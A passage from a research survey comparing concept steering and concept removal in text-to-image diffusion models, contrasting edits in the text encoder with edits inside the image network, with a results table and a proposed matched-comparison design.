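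The usual defense of steering through the text encoder is that a user who wants a smile, or no nudity, cares only about the picture. That is a fair standard for control, and the studies meet it to varying degrees. It also makes ordinary prompting the natural baseline, and the negative prompt's score on I2P shows how strong that baseline can be. Successful steering also shows that the image network responds to the edited direction, but not which internal features produce the response.

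The text encoder's output depends only on the prompt, so its features can't be used to detect properties of a picture that vary with the starting noise. If two runs of the same prompt draw a teapot, one with its spout to the left and the other with its spout to the right, the text features are identical in both. Editing the text features may still push the spout to one side, but they don't indicate where it would have been without the edit.

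A related problem is limiting an edit to one object. SAEdit can age one person in a picture because "man" and "woman" are separate words. In "three teapots on a shelf", all three teapots depend on the same word, so editing that word offers no direct way to crack only the middle one. Image-side methods can change just one, because they can add directions only inside an object's outline, as Xu and colleagues do. Kim and Ghadiyaram list edits to a selected region as future work.

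Content that the image network adds without being asked is a more complicated case. Shivam and colleagues measure how far each token's sparse code $z$ lies along the target direction $\hat d$, relative to the average $\mu$ for other prompts, and remove only that much:

$$\alpha = \max\big((z-\mu)\cdot\hat d,\,0\big), \qquad z' = z - s\,\alpha\,\hat d, \quad 0 \le s \le 1 .$$

If no token points towards the target, $\alpha$ is zero and the edit has no effect, even if the U-Net would draw the target anyway. Kim and Ghadiyaram subtract the same amount from every prompt, which can suppress unprompted content. This may explain part of their success on I2P, whose prompts don't always describe nudity. However, their edit also shifts prompts that need no correction.

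### Comparisons on the same model

Shivam and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison of the two sides. They tried to remove eight public figures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 while preserving similar people, such as removing Barack Obama but keeping Joe Biden. They gave every method the same prompts, starting noise, number of steps and guidance, and ran the rival steering methods at their best strength. Each score in the table rises the more the target changes and falls the more everything else changes. The first score uses CLIP, the second a face-recognition network and the third LPIPS.

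| Method | Where it acts | CLIP | Faces | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shivam and colleagues | Text encoder | 0.296 | 0.636 | 0.402 |
| Kim and Ghadiyaram | Text encoder | 0.279 | −0.077 | 0.038 |
| SAeUron | U-Net | 0.233 | 0.300 | 0.108 |
| Fixed vector, based on Surkov and colleagues | U-Net | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.033 |

One of the two text-side methods ranks first on all three scores, but the other ranks last on faces, so how a method applies its edit seems to matter at least as much as where it acts. Shivam and colleagues tuned their settings on Elon Musk, one of the eight targets.

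To test the dictionary itself more cleanly, they applied the same correction to the encoder's raw activations. This removed the targets slightly better than using the dictionary (0.399 compared with 0.387) but preserved less of similar people's faces (0.722 compared with 0.848). So on the text side, the dictionary makes removal more selective but isn't required to remove a concept.

The user study of SAEdit and FluxSpace also compares steering through the text encoder with steering inside the image generator on one model, Flux. The nudity scores allow the same kind of single-model comparison between a text-encoder dictionary and a bottleneck direction. In each case, the developers of the text-side method ran the comparison, and the methods differ in much more than where they act. For example, SAEdit learned from 12 million prompts, while FluxSpace needs no training.

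A matched comparison would use one model and train two dictionaries of the same size on the same prompts, one on the text encoder and one on the image tokens. The steering directions for both would come from the same pairs of prompts, and both edits would run at the same denoising steps. The edit strengths should be chosen on pictures separate from the test set, as *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does for Flux Schnell. The results should then be compared where both edits change the rest of the picture by the same amount. The network that scores the edits shouldn't be the one used to choose the strengths. Random directions and a rewritten prompt would serve as baselines. The test should include some edits that are easy to describe in words and some that depend on position, since either kind alone would favour one of the two dictionaries.

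Parts of this design already exist. The toolkit *DreamReader* (2026) can estimate and apply directions in text encoders and cross-attention layers through one interface. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) adapts seven steering methods to a single audio generator, including arithmetic on T5 embeddings and the use of sparse autoencoders on activations. Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium would be a convenient image model because its text and image streams have the same width, and *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) already adds vectors to the outputs of both. A researcher could fit the vectors for one stream at a time and compare each result with an edit made in the text encoder.
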